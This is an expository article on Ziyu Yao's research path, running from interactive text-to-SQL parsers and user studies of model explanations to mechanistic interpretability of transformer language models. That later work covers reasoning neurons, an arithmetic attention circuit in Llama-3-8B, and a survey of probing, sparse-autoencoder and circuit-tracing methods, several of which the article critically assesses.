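# Ziyu Yao on mechanistic interpretability methods for transformer language models

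## From database questions to the inside of language models, 2015 to 2024

Ziyu Yao is a computer scientist at George Mason University in Virginia. Her field is natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language, and part of her work is now in mechanistic interpretability, which explains a model's behaviour by describing its internal computations. She studies language models, neural networks that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Nearly all of them use a design called the transformer. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), which she wrote with four co-authors, is a guide for people new to this research. It starts from the question a researcher wants to answer, whereas earlier surveys were organized by technique. In 2026 the US National Science Foundation gave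 Yao a CAREER award of $674,100 over five years to study how language models write software, according to George Mason University's *NSF CAREER award allows researcher to look under AI's hood* (2026). She said there that people use these products daily, "but we have very limited understanding of how they actually work."

Yao came to mechanistic interpretability through work on databases. She earned a bachelor's degree in communication engineering from Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications in 2015, then moved to Ohio State University for a doctorate supervised by Huan Sun. Her 2021 dissertation was titled *On Advancing Natural Language Interfaces: Data Collection, Model Development, and User Interaction* (Yao, 2024). She interned at Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon University and Fujitsu before joining George Mason University as an assistant professor in August 2021.

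### Parsers that ask for help

A natural language interface lets someone who cannot program put a question to a database. The database accepts only formal queries, usually in a language called SQL, so a piece of software has to translate. Researchers call this translation semantic parsing. Take a table of basketball players and the question "how many schools or teams had jalen rose?" The right query is:

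`SELECT COUNT("School/Club Team") WHERE Player = "jalen rose"`

The WHERE part keeps only the rows for Jalen Rose, and the SELECT part counts the schools or clubs in those rows. One wrong component makes the whole query wrong. If the parser filters on the School/Club Team column instead of Player, the database looks for a school called Jalen Rose, finds none and returns zero. Zero can look like a real answer, and the user would have trouble noticing the mistake because she did not know the number to begin with.

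Yao, Su and colleagues (2019), in *Model-based Interactive Semantic Parsing*, proposed that the parser should check with the user while it is still building the query. Their system wraps around an existing parser, which assembles a query one component at a time, and it works in a loop:

1. The system keeps a state, which is simply the partial query so far.
2. After each new component, an error detector looks at the probability that the parser assigned to it. A probability below a fixed threshold, say 0.95, triggers a question.
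3. A set of hand-written templates turns the component into plain English, along the lines of "Does the system need to consider any conditions about Player?" The user answers yes or no.
4. On a yes, the parser goes on to the next component. On a no, the system forbids that choice and the parser offers its next-best one, up to three alternatives. If the user rejects them all, the original choice stands.

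The last step needs no extra training because the system only narrows the options of an existing parser. An earlier interactive system, DialSQL, needed a second neural network for this step.

Yao and colleagues tested the design on WikiSQL, a collection of 80,654 questions paired with SQL queries over Wikipedia tables. They used a simulated user that answered the system's questions by consulting the correct query. With SQLova, then the best openly available parser for that dataset, the share of queries that returned the right result rose from 85.3% to 93.9%, at an average of 0.77 questions per query. With the weaker parser SQLNet, the system produced the correct query 72.9% of the time at 1.1 questions per query, compared with a reported 69.0% at 2.4 questions for DialSQL. On Spider, a harder dataset whose queries often combine several tables, the accuracy of the parser used there rose from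 19.0% to 30.0% at almost four questions per query.

Real people helped much less. Three graduate students who knew only basic SQL worked through 100 sampled questions for each parser, and the share of fully correct queries was as follows.

| Parser and dataset | No questions asked | Simulated user | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQLNet, WikiSQL | 58.0% | 77.0% | 63.3% |
| SQLova, WikiSQL | 83.0% | 92.0% | 83.7% |
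| SyntaxSQLNet, Spider | 18.0% | 29.0% | 23.0% |

For SQLova the gain nearly vanished, and by the other measure, whether the query returns the right result, accuracy fell from 89.0% to 88.0%. Yao and colleagues attributed most of the shortfall to the test itself. The students had not written the questions and sometimes could not tell what they meant; "name the city for kanjiža" is hard to help with unless you know that Kanjiža is an urban settlement. When the students could see the table and the correct query beforehand, SQLova's accuracy rose to 90.7%. That supports the explanation, but it is a generous test because the students had already seen the query they were helping the system find. It remained unknown how well the system would work for users asking their own questions.

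The 2019 system also did not learn from users' answers, so someone who corrected the Jalen Rose query could get the same wrong column again later. In *An Imitation Game for Learning Semantic Parsers from User Interaction*, Yao, Tang and colleagues (2020) turned the corrections into training data, using a method from imitation learning, in which a system learns by copying a demonstrator's choices.

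SQLova builds the Jalen Rose query in five decisions: the column to return, the operation on it (COUNT), the column to filter on, the operator (=) and the value. Suppose that at the third decision it ranks School/Club Team highest, but with a probability under the threshold. The system asks the user, who chooses Player, and the parser finishes the query from there. The system stores this correction as a demonstration to train on. It also stores the other four decisions, assuming that any choice the parser gave a probability of at least 0.95 is right. If the user answers "None of the above options", the example gets a weight of zero, so it has no effect on training. After every 1,000 questions, the researchers retrained the parser on everything collected so far.

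Keeping the parser's own high-probability choices makes the method cheap. It can also poison the training data, and the paper's theoretical analysis works out by how much. Let T be the number of decisions in a query and ε the average error per decision of the best parser that training could find. Define the cost of a parser as its expected number of wrong decisions per query, judging each decision as though all the earlier ones were right. With experts labelling every decision, the cost is Tε. For the imitation method, Yao and colleagues derive the bound

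cost ≤ T(ε + 2Tℓe) + a constant,

where ℓ is the largest loss on any single decision (at most 1) and e is the average probability that the parser makes a wrong choice without asking. The penalty grows with the square of the query's length and disappears when e is zero. The proof assumes a convex loss function, which neural networks do not have, so it is a guide to what matters more than a guarantee. What matters is e: how often the parser is wrong at high probability.

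The experiments support this. Starting from 10% of WikiSQL's 56,355 training examples and learning the rest from simulated users, the system reached 77.6% accuracy on the test questions, against 79.4% for a parser trained on complete expert annotations, and used under 10% as many annotations. This count includes each query component an expert labels (five for the Jalen Rose query) and each question a user answers. Starting from 5% of the data gave 76.1%. With a 1% start, about 500 examples, the initial parser assigned high probability to too many of its mistakes, and the method fell far behind. An idealised version that always recognised its own errors matched the expert-trained parser with 6% of the annotations.

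Every user in these experiments was simulated, and the 2019 trial had already shown how much simulation can overstate an interactive system's performance. The more persistent problem was overconfidence. The authors observed that neural parsers tended toward it even when trained on more data. Both systems use the parser's output probability to decide when to ask for help, so they miss a mistake made at 99% probability.

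### Explaining a parser to its user

One response is to show people why the parser produced a given query and let them judge. By the early 2020s, general-purpose language models, which write SQL from left to right, had caught up with parsers designed around SQL grammar, but nobody could fully explain why they did so well. Yao studied this question with her doctoral student Daking Rai, later the survey's first author.

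Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Large Language Model-Based Neural Semantic Parsers (Student Abstract)*, compared several kinds of feature attribution, meaning explanations that score how much each part of the input contributed to an output. Their subject was a parser built on the language model T5, with questions from Spider. Its input consists of the question together with the names of the database's tables and columns, and the authors treated each piece of the SQL output as a separate prediction to explain. They tried:

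- LIME, which varies the input slightly, watches the output and fits a simple model to the results;
- the Shapley value, an idea from game theory that credits each input feature with its average marginal contribution, and Kernel SHAP, a faster way to estimate it;
- LERG_L and LERG_S, which adapt LIME and the Shapley value to models that generate sequences;
- the model's own attention weights, averaged over the heads of the last layer.

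An explanation can look sensible and still misdescribe the model, so the study tested faithfulness separately, with two measurements. The sufficiency test kept only the input features that a method ranked highest and measured the model's perplexity, which is higher when the model gives the output a lower probability. If those features drove the prediction, perplexity should stay low. The necessity test removed the same features, which should make perplexity jump. LERG_S did best on both tests, with Kernel SHAP close behind. Attention weights, which take almost no computation, beat LIME and LERG_L.

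The authors then read LERG_S explanations by hand for 20 correct and 20 incorrect outputs. They judged 85% of the explanations for correct outputs plausible, meaning in line with human intuition, and 70% of those for incorrect ones. They found the rest partly plausible. A plausible explanation is therefore weak evidence that the query is right. At those rates, if a parser is right half the time, seeing a plausible explanation would raise the chance of a correct answer from 50% to about 55%. The samples are tiny (17 of 20 against 14 of 20), so the difference could easily be luck, in which case plausibility would be even weaker evidence. In one case, the parser made an understandable mistake, choosing a column named "hp" where the query needed "horsepower".

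*Understanding the Effect of Algorithm Transparency of Model Explanations* (Rai, Weiland and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary users would do any better with such explanations. The researchers recruited 97 undergraduates with no programming background through George Mason's psychology department. For each of 30 database questions, the students saw the parser's answer with an explanation, judged whether the answer was correct, and then learned whether it was. The parser, again a version of T5, had answered 17 of the 30 correctly. The researchers chose a mediocre model to get a fair number of mistakes.

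Participants were randomly assigned to three groups. The low-transparency group saw a single confidence score, the average probability the model gave to the pieces of its query. The medium-transparency group also saw the question with its influential words highlighted using LERG_S. The high-transparency group saw all of this plus a step-by-step explanation of the query in plain English, showing what each step did to the database.

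| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers recognised as correct | 68.8% | 68.6% | 72.8% |
| Wrong answers recognised as wrong | 49.5% | 48.6% | 45.3% |
| All judgments right | 60.4% | 59.9% | 60.9% |
| Average seconds per question | 17.2 | 18.0 | 36.1 |

Participants in the high group spent twice as long on each question but were no more accurate overall. Accepting every answer without reading it would have scored 56.7%, and participants with explanations beat that by only about one question in thirty. They missed more than half of the parser's mistakes. The study had no group without explanations, so its results don't show whether even that small margin came from the explanations or from common sense.

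The explanations slightly changed how much people relied on the parser. The high group accepted about 19.5 of the 30 answers and each of the other groups about 18.3, as calculated from the table. Rai and colleagues suggest that the detailed explanations either persuaded people or overwhelmed them. The confidence scores were little use, since the model's confidence was nearly always above 95%. One participant found it interesting that the system "was 99.99% certain, but was actually incorrect", and another called it "often wrong but still convincing".

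The authors favour the medium level. Accuracy and time spent per question both trended upward over the session in that group and downward in the other two. Trust, measured by a standard questionnaire before and after, fell in every group but least in the medium one. These results are suggestive, and fatigue with the long explanations is a plausible explanation. But the medium group also had the lowest overall accuracy of the three, by a very small margin. It is also odd to value the smallest drop in trust, since participants had just watched the parser get 13 answers out of 30 wrong and some loss of trust was the correct response.

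### The parts of a transformer

Most of these explanations relate a model's input to its output without describing what happens in between. In August 2023 Yao announced a National Science Foundation grant with Kevin Moran and Denys Poshyvanyk to interpret language models of source code, and by the following spring her homepage listed interpretability among her main topics. The survey expresses hope that explanations from inside the model will one day serve users better. Following that work requires a basic understanding of how the model works.

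A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Rai and colleagues write the effect of layer l on one token's vector as

h^l = h^(l-1) + a^l + f^l

where h^l is the vector after the layer, a^l the output of the layer's attention part and f^l the output of its feed-forward part. This running vector is the residual stream. Layers only ever add to it, so a researcher can ask what each addition contributed.

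Each layer has several attention heads, which carry information between tokens. A head computes how relevant each token up to and including the current one is, then adds a weighted mix of their information to the current token's stream. The feed-forward part works on each token separately. Apart from a constant term, its output can be read as a sum over many neurons, f^l = m_1v_1 + m_2v_2 + …, where each v is a fixed vector learned in training and each m is a strength that depends on what is in the stream at that point. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's vector by an output matrix to get a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

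Vocabulary projection applies that output matrix to a vector from the middle of the model. The best-known version, the logit lens, dates from 2020. If an intermediate vector scores highest on "pancakes", "coffee" and "bread", it probably encodes something about breakfast. This evidence is only correlational, since the model may never use that information. The method can also mislead in early layers, whose vectors may not be in the format that the output matrix is suited to. In the early layers of the model BLOOM, the top token is often just the input token.

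Ablation directly tests whether a model uses a component. The researcher removes the component's contribution while the model runs, by replacing it with zeros or adding random noise, and checks whether the behaviour persists. If the model completes "The capital city of France is" with "Paris" until a particular head is zeroed, that head looks necessary. But zeroing can also put the model in a state that never occurred in training, and it may then fail for reasons unrelated to recalling the capital. Replacing the head's output with its average over many prompts, or with its output on a prompt about Italy, reduces that risk.

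## Arithmetic neurons and chain-of-thought prompts, 2024

A chain-of-thought prompt leads a language model to write out intermediate steps before its answer, usually by showing it some worked examples. One common example concerns a grove of 15 trees that has 21 after a day of planting. The solution describes the change in words, gives the equation "21 - 15 = 6" and ends with "The answer is 6." By 2023, several research groups had altered such examples one part at a time. Removing the equations or the words lowered accuracy, while replacing the correct results with wrong numbers made little difference, and nobody had explained why. Rai and Yao (2024), in *An Investigation of Neuron Activation as a Unified Lens to Explain Chain-of-Thought*, looked for the reason in the model's feed-forward neurons. They studied Llama2-7B, Meta's seven-billion-parameter model, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school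 word problems that take two to eight steps to solve.

### Finding the neurons

In the sum of neurons that makes up a feed-forward layer's output, m_1v_1 + m_2v_2 + …, each neuron's strength, or coefficient, is

m_j = f(x · k_j)

where x is the token's current vector, k_j is a fixed pattern that neuron j responds to, and f is a fixed non-linear function.

For example, vocabulary projection shows that the vector of L21N7027 (neuron 7,027 in layer 21) favours "+", "&", "and" and "plus", along with words for "and" in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. If the vector scored 0.5 on "+" (an invented figure), a coefficient of 3 would raise the model's score for "+" by about 1.5, provided later layers didn't interfere. With a coefficient of zero, the neuron would add nothing.

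This way of reading neurons came from Mor Geva and colleagues, who in 2022 made a model's language less toxic by turning up neurons that favoured non-toxic words. They had sorted the neurons by hand. Llama2-7B has about 350,000 of them, so Rai and Yao automated the search:

1. They ran the model on 20 GSM8K problems and kept the 20 neurons with the largest coefficients in each layer at each step of the output.
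2. For each of seven concepts they wrote a short list of seed words, such as "add", "sum" and "plus" for addition. They dropped any neuron that did not have at least two seed words among its 20 highest-scoring tokens.
3. They showed GPT-4 the top tokens of the remaining neurons and asked whether each neuron promoted the concept. This took about 1,300 queries.

They report 113 neurons, but their counts by concept add up to 112: 65 for logical connectors such as "then" and "therefore", 18 for addition, 14 for calculation, 6 for equality, 5 for multiplication, and 2 each for subtraction and division. A manual check of GPT-4's labels produced no objections. In a sample solution, the connector neurons were most active at the start of sentences and the arithmetic neurons within equations.

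The labels are rough. L27N10751, for example, favours both "plus" and "minus". The search also covers only large positive coefficients. Llama models use gated neurons, in which a second factor multiplies the activation function's output and can make the coefficient negative. A neuron with a negative coefficient subtracts its vector from the residual stream, as Gerstner and Schütze (2025) note in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*. At a coefficient of -3, L21N7027 would lower the score of "+", and a ranking by largest coefficient would miss it.

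### Corrupting them

To test whether the model needs these neurons, Rai and Yao added random noise to their vectors and ran GSM8K again. Accuracy fell from 16.83% to 4.54%. Adding noise to the same number of randomly chosen neurons reduced it only to 11.37%. They concluded that the neurons they had found, which they call reasoning neurons, are necessary for arithmetic reasoning.

The gap is large, but the comparison is biased toward their conclusion. The noise is inside the weighted sum, so the model multiplies it by each neuron's coefficient. The search had selected reasoning neurons for their large coefficients, which averaged 2.51 on the full prompt, compared with 1.15 for random neurons, so the reasoning neurons probably added about twice as much noise. Equally active neurons unrelated to arithmetic would have been a fairer control.

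The experiment also did not include a task without arithmetic. More than half of the neurons promote connecting words, which a model needs for most writing, and damage to general language ability would lower a GSM8K score too. Disabling a few units can cause such damage. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that zeroing seven well-chosen units in Llama-3.3-70B reduced its score to zero on all seven benchmarks they tried, from factual questions to programming.

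In a preliminary check on a newer model, Llama3-8B, the search found 112 similar neurons, but adding even a little noise to 10 or 20 random neurons cut accuracy from 45.23% to under 2%. If noise in almost any neurons destroys the ability, the test can't identify the ones responsible for it. Rai and Yao attribute the drop to noise pushing the model's activations outside their normal range. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) gives some evidence for this. In its experiments, adding noise to the input disrupted attention patterns that stayed intact when another ordinary input was substituted. Noise may have had the same effect to a lesser degree in Llama2-7B, where adding it to random neurons lowered accuracy by five and a half points.

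### Comparing the prompts

Rai and Yao then used the neurons to explain the earlier findings about prompts. They treated a neuron as activated whenever its coefficient was among the ten largest in its layer, and counted the activations of reasoning neurons while the model processed each version of an eight-example prompt.

| Version of the prompt | Accuracy | Activations | Average coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
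| Full | 16.83% | 1,119 | 2.51 |
| No equations | 12.58% | 842 | 2.29 |
| No text, equations only | 13.41% | 783 | 2.62 |
| Addition problems only | 13.26% | 1,350 | 2.65 |
| Multiplication problems only | 13.13% | 1,051 | 2.17 |
| Wrong numbers as results | 16.45% | 1,139 | 2.47 |
| Names as results | 7.58% | 1,087 | 2.50 |

Some of these results fit the theory well. Removing the equations or the text lowers both activations and accuracy, and wrong numbers ("21 - 15 = 1") leave both almost unchanged. But the activation figures are totals over the whole prompt, and a prompt without its text has fewer tokens on which a neuron could activate. Activations of the connector neurons fell from 226 to 85 without the text, as one would expect after deleting most of the connectors.

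The addition-only prompt is harder to explain, because it produced the most activations of all but its accuracy was three and a half points below the full prompt's. Rai and Yao reply that the mix of activations matters as well as the total. This prompt activated addition neurons more than the full prompt did (651 activations against 599) and division neurons less (13 against 28). The multiplication-only prompt shows a clearer bias, with 322 addition activations. But the addition-only prompt also raised the activations of *multiplication* neurons from 98 to 173, which is hard to reconcile with a bias toward addition. The two single-operation prompts also use mostly different word problems from the full prompt, so the operations were not the only difference.

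The last row is harder for the theory to explain. The examples in this prompt give names as results, as in "21 - 15 = Dawson". Researchers call these out-of-distribution labels because they fall outside the range of normal answers. Accuracy drops by more than half, but the reasoning neurons' activity barely changes. Rai and Yao therefore compared *all* the activated neurons at the positions where the results had changed. The full prompt shared 63.05% of them with the wrong-number prompt and only 14.91% with the name prompt. They take this as evidence that neuron activation can still explain performance. A simpler reading is that the model represents two numbers more similarly than a number and a name. The model's output also suggests an explanation that doesn't depend on neuron activation, which is that the model copied the examples. Given a problem about selling duck eggs, it wrote "16 -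 3 = Dylan eggs" and concluded "The answer is Dylan", which can't be marked correct.

The correlation between total activations and accuracy across all seven prompts, calculated from the table, is about 0.12. Without the name prompt, it rises to only about a third. The average coefficient is also weakly correlated with accuracy, at about 0.05.

In a separate test of four short instructions without worked examples, Rai and Yao did find a positive correlation between accuracy and the reasoning neurons' average coefficients during the answer. Accuracy ranged from 4.47% for "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step" to 11.06% for "Break this down". The number of arithmetic words in the output showed no such relationship with accuracy. They suggested that neuron activity might one day predict how well a prompt works without anyone marking the answers. Four prompts are too few to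 establish that, since even a perfect ranking would occur by chance one time in 24.

*NEX* (2026) takes the idea further, using neuron activity to rank models and their reasoning without marked answers. Copying the neurons it scored as useful from the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B into the ordinary version raised accuracy by 7.77 points on average, while copying the low-scoring ones lowered it by 0.13. This intervention is better evidence than a correlation alone, which can mislead. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) could read from a small model's activations whether its arithmetic reasoning was on the right track, but pushing the activations in the direction associated with correct reasoning did not reliably improve it.

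Rai and Yao describe activating these neurons as "necessary but not sufficient" for reasoning. The name prompt directly shows that activation is not sufficient. The claim that it is necessary depends on the noise test. They define a mechanism as necessary if the model cannot show the ability without it, but the corrupted model still solved 4.54% of the test problems, about 60 of 1,319. They also warn that the measure can easily mislead, because a prompt could activate the neurons by having the model recite arithmetic words without reasoning. The evidence supports, at most, the claim that some of these neurons help Llama2-7B with word problems.

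In *How Chain-of-Thought Works?*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) offer a competing explanation for why the prompts work. They measured how closely models' answers to GSM8K problems followed the layout of a worked solution: quantities, an operation, a result, then a final statement. Across different prompts, this correlated with accuracy at 0.75 to 0.92, depending on the model. Chain-of-thought prompts also reduced the number of active neurons (those with a positive output) in the last layers on GSM8K, but increased it on tasks with a fixed list of answers. These are correlations too, but they make it less plausible that such prompts work by activating more neurons.

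### Following information between tokens

The biggest limitation Rai and Yao named was that they studied neurons one at a time and left out attention. They returned to this in *All for One* (Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues, 2025), written with Siddarth Mamidanna of the University of California, Santa Cruz, and Yilun Zhou. *All for One* studies mental arithmetic, meaning problems such as "42 + 20 - 15 =" that a model answers in a single token with no written steps.

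A person might work out 42 + 20 first and then subtract 15. A transformer could do the same by computing 62 at the token "20" and passing the result to later tokens. To test whether this intermediate step is necessary, the team used two techniques they had developed to remove as much of the computation in Llama-3-8B as they could without losing the right answers.

Context-aware mean ablation makes a token "wait" through the early layers by replacing its vector with an average over many prompts of the same form that share that token but have different numbers elsewhere. For the "20" in the example, the average preserves the information that this is the number 20 in the second position of a sum, but erases the information that the first number was 42. Because it is an average of normal activations, it avoids much of the trouble that noise had caused in the same model. With four cruder methods,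 such as reusing the token's original embedding, the model got no answers right.

Attention-based peeking controls which tokens can read from which others in a given layer. It sets the attention score of every forbidden connection to minus infinity, so its weight becomes zero. The team always kept the connection to the start-of-text marker, because models rely on it heavily and removing it ruined performance.

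For sums of the form A + B + C, the stripped-down model that still worked has three stages (the model's 32 layers are numbered from 0):

- In layers 0 to 14, every token waits and learns nothing specific about the other numbers.
- In layers 15 and 16, the last token reads from all the others.
- In layers 17 to 31, the last token finishes the calculation alone.

The team call this the All-for-One subgraph. Its faithfulness, the share of problems the full model gets right that the subgraph also gets right, was 99.5% on A + B + C. So the model doesn't need to compute A + B at an earlier token. The same subgraph scored between 96.7% and 99.5% on four types of three-number problem in the related Llama-3.1-8B. On two-number multiplication, it scored only 71.0% in Llama-3-8B and 50.3% in Llama-3.1-8B. In two older models, Pythia and GPT-J, the best versions of the subgraph needed seven or eight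 layers of transfer and recovered only 44% to 79% of the correct answers.

A stripped-down model might use a shortcut that the full model does not, so the team also tested the intact Llama-3-8B. Blocking the last token from attending to the others in layer 15 alone greatly reduced accuracy on every task, and doing so in layer 16 reduced it on all but two. With 59 of the 64 attention heads in these two layers removed, the full model kept 98.8% accuracy on A + B + C. Of the five remaining heads, one attends mainly to the first number, one to the second and one to the third.

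The 2024 counts showed which neurons were active as the model read a prompt, but not whether those neurons were enough to produce an answer. In this experiment, the model still produced the answer after nearly all connections between tokens were removed, so the remaining connections are sufficient for these sums. The numbers reach the last token about halfway through the model, and the correct answer becomes visible under vocabulary projection at around layer 24.

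Other researchers have since found much the same boundary. In *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, Yan (2026) copied the last token's vector from one three-digit addition problem into another. By Mamidanna and colleagues' numbering, this never transferred the answer up to layer 15 and always did from layer 16 on. *Memory or Reasoning?* (2025) likewise reports that models gather mixed expressions at the last token without working step by step across tokens, though for some expressions they form an intermediate result at the last token itself. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports a finding that fits less well. Attention mostly carries only one of the two numbers to the last token in a form that vocabulary projection can reveal, and the paper conjectures that the other arrives in some less explicit form.

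The subgraph works only on a narrow range of inputs. It needs a model that stores each number as a single token, which rules out Qwen and Gemma. It handles "The sum of A and B is" perfectly. But its faithfulness falls to 0.5% on "John has A cookies. Jane has B cookies. Together they have" and to 0.1% on a line of Python code. GSM8K consists of word problems like the cookie example, so the circuit cannot account for the results of 2024. It may cover the step in a written solution where the model has to complete "21 - 15 =" with 6. Mamidanna and colleagues did not test that case, nor did they identify which feed-forward neurons do the arithmetic once the numbers have arrived.

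## The survey's guide to studying a model, 2024 to 2025

In their work on arithmetic, Rai and Yao asked which neurons represent a concept and how numbers reach the answer. These questions need different methods and different checks. Their survey with Yilun Zhou, Shi Feng and Abulhair Saparov sorts the field by such questions and gives a procedure for each.

The survey first appeared in July 2024. By March 2025 the authors had expanded it to cover newer work, including an October 2024 paper from which they took their definition of the field. A later revision moves an outline of the procedures ahead of the material on techniques and adds tables comparing them. The account below follows the March 2025 text and, for ablation, the later revision. Yao and Rai (2025) taught the same material at the International Conference on Machine Learning on 14 July 2025, in their *ICML 2025 Tutorial on Mechanistic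 Interpretability for Language Models*.

Rai and colleagues call their approach task-centric. A reader might start with a question, such as whether a model detects what language a text is in, and the guide leads to the techniques that could answer it and the weaknesses of each. They contrast this with two other surveys from 2024 that are organized by technique, one by Ferrando and colleagues and the other Bereska and Gavves's *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*. The contrast is a little overstated, since the March 2025 text has ten pages on techniques before the guide begins.

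### What counts as mechanistic

Researchers coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish their work from methods that look only at a model's inputs and outputs, such as the LIME scores that Yao's group had computed for database queries. But other researchers were already looking inside models, for example by analysing attention. Some have proposed that mechanistic work is different because it works up from small parts such as neurons, while other work works down from the model's overall behaviour. Rai and colleagues point out that the two approaches often overlap in practice, because both study neurons and representations.

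In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) describe four uses of the term "mechanistic". The narrow technical use requires a claim about causes, and the broad technical use covers any exploration of a model's internals. The other two are cultural, and one of them refers to a particular movement of researchers. Rai and colleagues adopt the broad technical use and include any work that seeks to describe a model's internals. Bereska and Gavves set a stricter standard, describing the goal as "a granular, causal understanding".

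The broad definition helps newcomers by including earlier work. Several researchers had complained that mechanistic studies ignored this literature and reinvented its techniques, which the broad definition makes less likely. But it also counts a list of words promoted by some internal vector as mechanistic, even if nobody has shown that the model uses the vector. Evidence about causes therefore has to come from the checks within each study.

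### Finding features

A feature is a property of the input that people can understand and that is present in the model's activations. Given the word "dog", a model may represent that a dog is an animal, is a pet and has four legs. Researchers can test whether an activation encodes a particular feature, which is a targeted study, or look for whatever features it encodes without choosing any in advance, which is an open-ended study.

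The usual tool for a targeted study is a probe, a small classifier that tries to predict the feature from the activations. Rai and colleagues illustrate it with work by Gurnee and colleagues (2023), who looked for 100 features in seven language models. To find out whether the first feed-forward layer encodes that a text is in French, they did the following:

1. They collected texts, labelled each one as French or not, and set some aside for testing.
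2. They ran the texts through the model and recorded the layer's activations. For a text of several tokens, they took the mean or maximum of each activation across the tokens.
3. They trained a classifier that could draw on at most k neurons. To choose these, they trained a series of classifiers with smaller and smaller values of k, each time keeping only the neurons with the largest weights.
4. They tested the classifier on the texts they had set aside, using the F1 score. This combines precision, the share of texts flagged as French that really are French, with recall, the share of French texts that the classifier flags.

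They then repeated this for other layers and models. The limit on neurons makes the probe "sparse" and lets the researchers tell where the feature is as well as whether it is there.

Precision and recall can also show that the label is wrong. Suppose the test set has 1,000 French texts and the probe flags 300 texts, 294 of them French (these figures are invented). Precision is 98% but recall is 29%, so the F1 score is 45%. The neurons may be responding to something narrower than French, such as French nouns.

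A high score shows only that the information can be read from the model, which may never use it. The score also depends on the texts being compared. Some neurons respond both to French and to Base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. If the non-French texts include no Base64, such a neuron will seem to respond only to French.

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction, a particular combination of many neurons. Features that share neurons can interfere with each other, but only a few are active at any moment, so the interference stays manageable. If this is right, single neurons are often the wrong unit to study.

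For an open-ended study, vocabulary projection is the quickest way to start because the basic version needs no training, but it shows only what bears on the next word. A vector might hold information that the model will use five words later, and the top-scoring tokens may not reveal it. Patchscopes, a method that Ghandeharioun and colleagues published in 2024, addresses this by having a model put the vector into words. To find out what a model has stored after reading "Amazon's former CEO", the researcher gives a second run the prompt "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?" and replaces the activation at the question mark with the stored one. If the run continues with "Jeff Bezos", the activation appears to contain his name. But the second run does its own computation, so it might have produced the name from a vector that held only the company and the job.

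Sparse autoencoders address superposition directly. Such a network takes an activation x, a list of d numbers, and rewrites it as a longer list z of s numbers, most of them zero. It then tries to rebuild x from z:

z = ReLU(W_e x + b_e)

x̂ = W_d z + b_d

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, x̂ is the rebuilt activation, and training sets the matrices W and the constants b. In its standard form, training minimises the loss

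L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the entries of z, multiplied by a constant λ that sets the strength of the penalty. A larger λ leaves fewer units active, which makes each one easier to interpret but worsens the reconstruction. The penalty also grows with the size of each entry, which pushes the network to underestimate how strongly a feature is present.

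Bricken and colleagues (2023) used this method on a one-layer language model. After training the autoencoder on activations from the model's own training text, they built an interface that showed the passages that activated each unit of z, the tokens the unit made more or less likely, and the effect of ablating it. People then labelled the units (a label might be "phrases about music") and rated their confidence in each label from 0 to 3. Other researchers have had language models write and score the labels. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which Rai and Yao co-wrote, divides such explanations into input-based and output-based ones. The music label is input-based because it comes from the text that activates the unit. A researcher can test it on the output side by increasing the unit's activation while the model runs and checking whether musical words become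 more likely.

People find these units easier to interpret than neurons, but Rai and colleagues list several problems. The reconstruction is never exact, so a study of z leaves out part of what the model computes. Rare concepts may not get a unit. A unit may also reflect a pattern in the autoencoder's training text without affecting the model's behaviour, so the output-side test is essential.

Linear probes and sparse autoencoders also rely on the assumption that features correspond to directions in the space of activations. Good evidence supports this for sentiment, truth and refusal, among others. But in 2024 Engels and colleagues found that models represent the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can capture. A researcher looking for one direction per feature could find parts of the circle and miss its overall structure.

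### Tracing a circuit

To explain how a model gets from an input to an answer, and not only what it represents, a researcher looks for a circuit, the part of the model's computational graph that carries out the behaviour. Rai and colleagues give five steps for doing this and illustrate them with one of the first circuit studies of a language model, in which Wang and colleagues (2022) investigated how GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is Mary, the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification.

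The researcher first chooses a behaviour and a dataset that displays it. Wang and colleagues generated sentences of this form for their dataset. The model should already be good at the task, since otherwise there may be no stable mechanism to find.

The researcher next defines a graph by choosing which parts of the model to treat as nodes and identifying the connections between them. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Every head writes to the residual stream and can therefore influence any head in a later layer, which gives 9,504 possible connections between heads. Wang and colleagues used only heads as nodes, counting the same head at different token positions separately. They left out the feed-forward layers, so their result can't show what those layers contribute.

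The third step is localization, finding the nodes and connections that matter. The researcher ablates each candidate and measures the effect, which depends heavily on what replaces the original output.

| Replacement | How it can mislead |
|---|---|
| Zeros | The model may never have met this value in training |
| The original output plus random noise | The same problem, and the amount of noise is arbitrary |
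| The average output over many prompts | The average may be unlike any real output |
| The output from one other prompt (resampling) | The result depends on which prompt the researcher picks |

The days of the week show how averaging can fail. If a component's outputs for the seven days lie on a circle, their average is the centre of the circle, which does not correspond to any day. Resampling avoids this by using an output the model produced on another prompt, but it removes only the information that differs between the two prompts. If the replacement prompt has different names in the same order, the information about word order remains.

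Researchers can also work in the other direction, starting from a corrupted run that gives the wrong answer and restoring one component at a time. Ablation finds components that are necessary for the right answer, while restoration finds components that are sufficient to recover it, at least partly. The two methods can give different results. For example, if either of two heads can supply Mary's name, ablating one doesn't change the answer, but restoring one may be enough to recover it.

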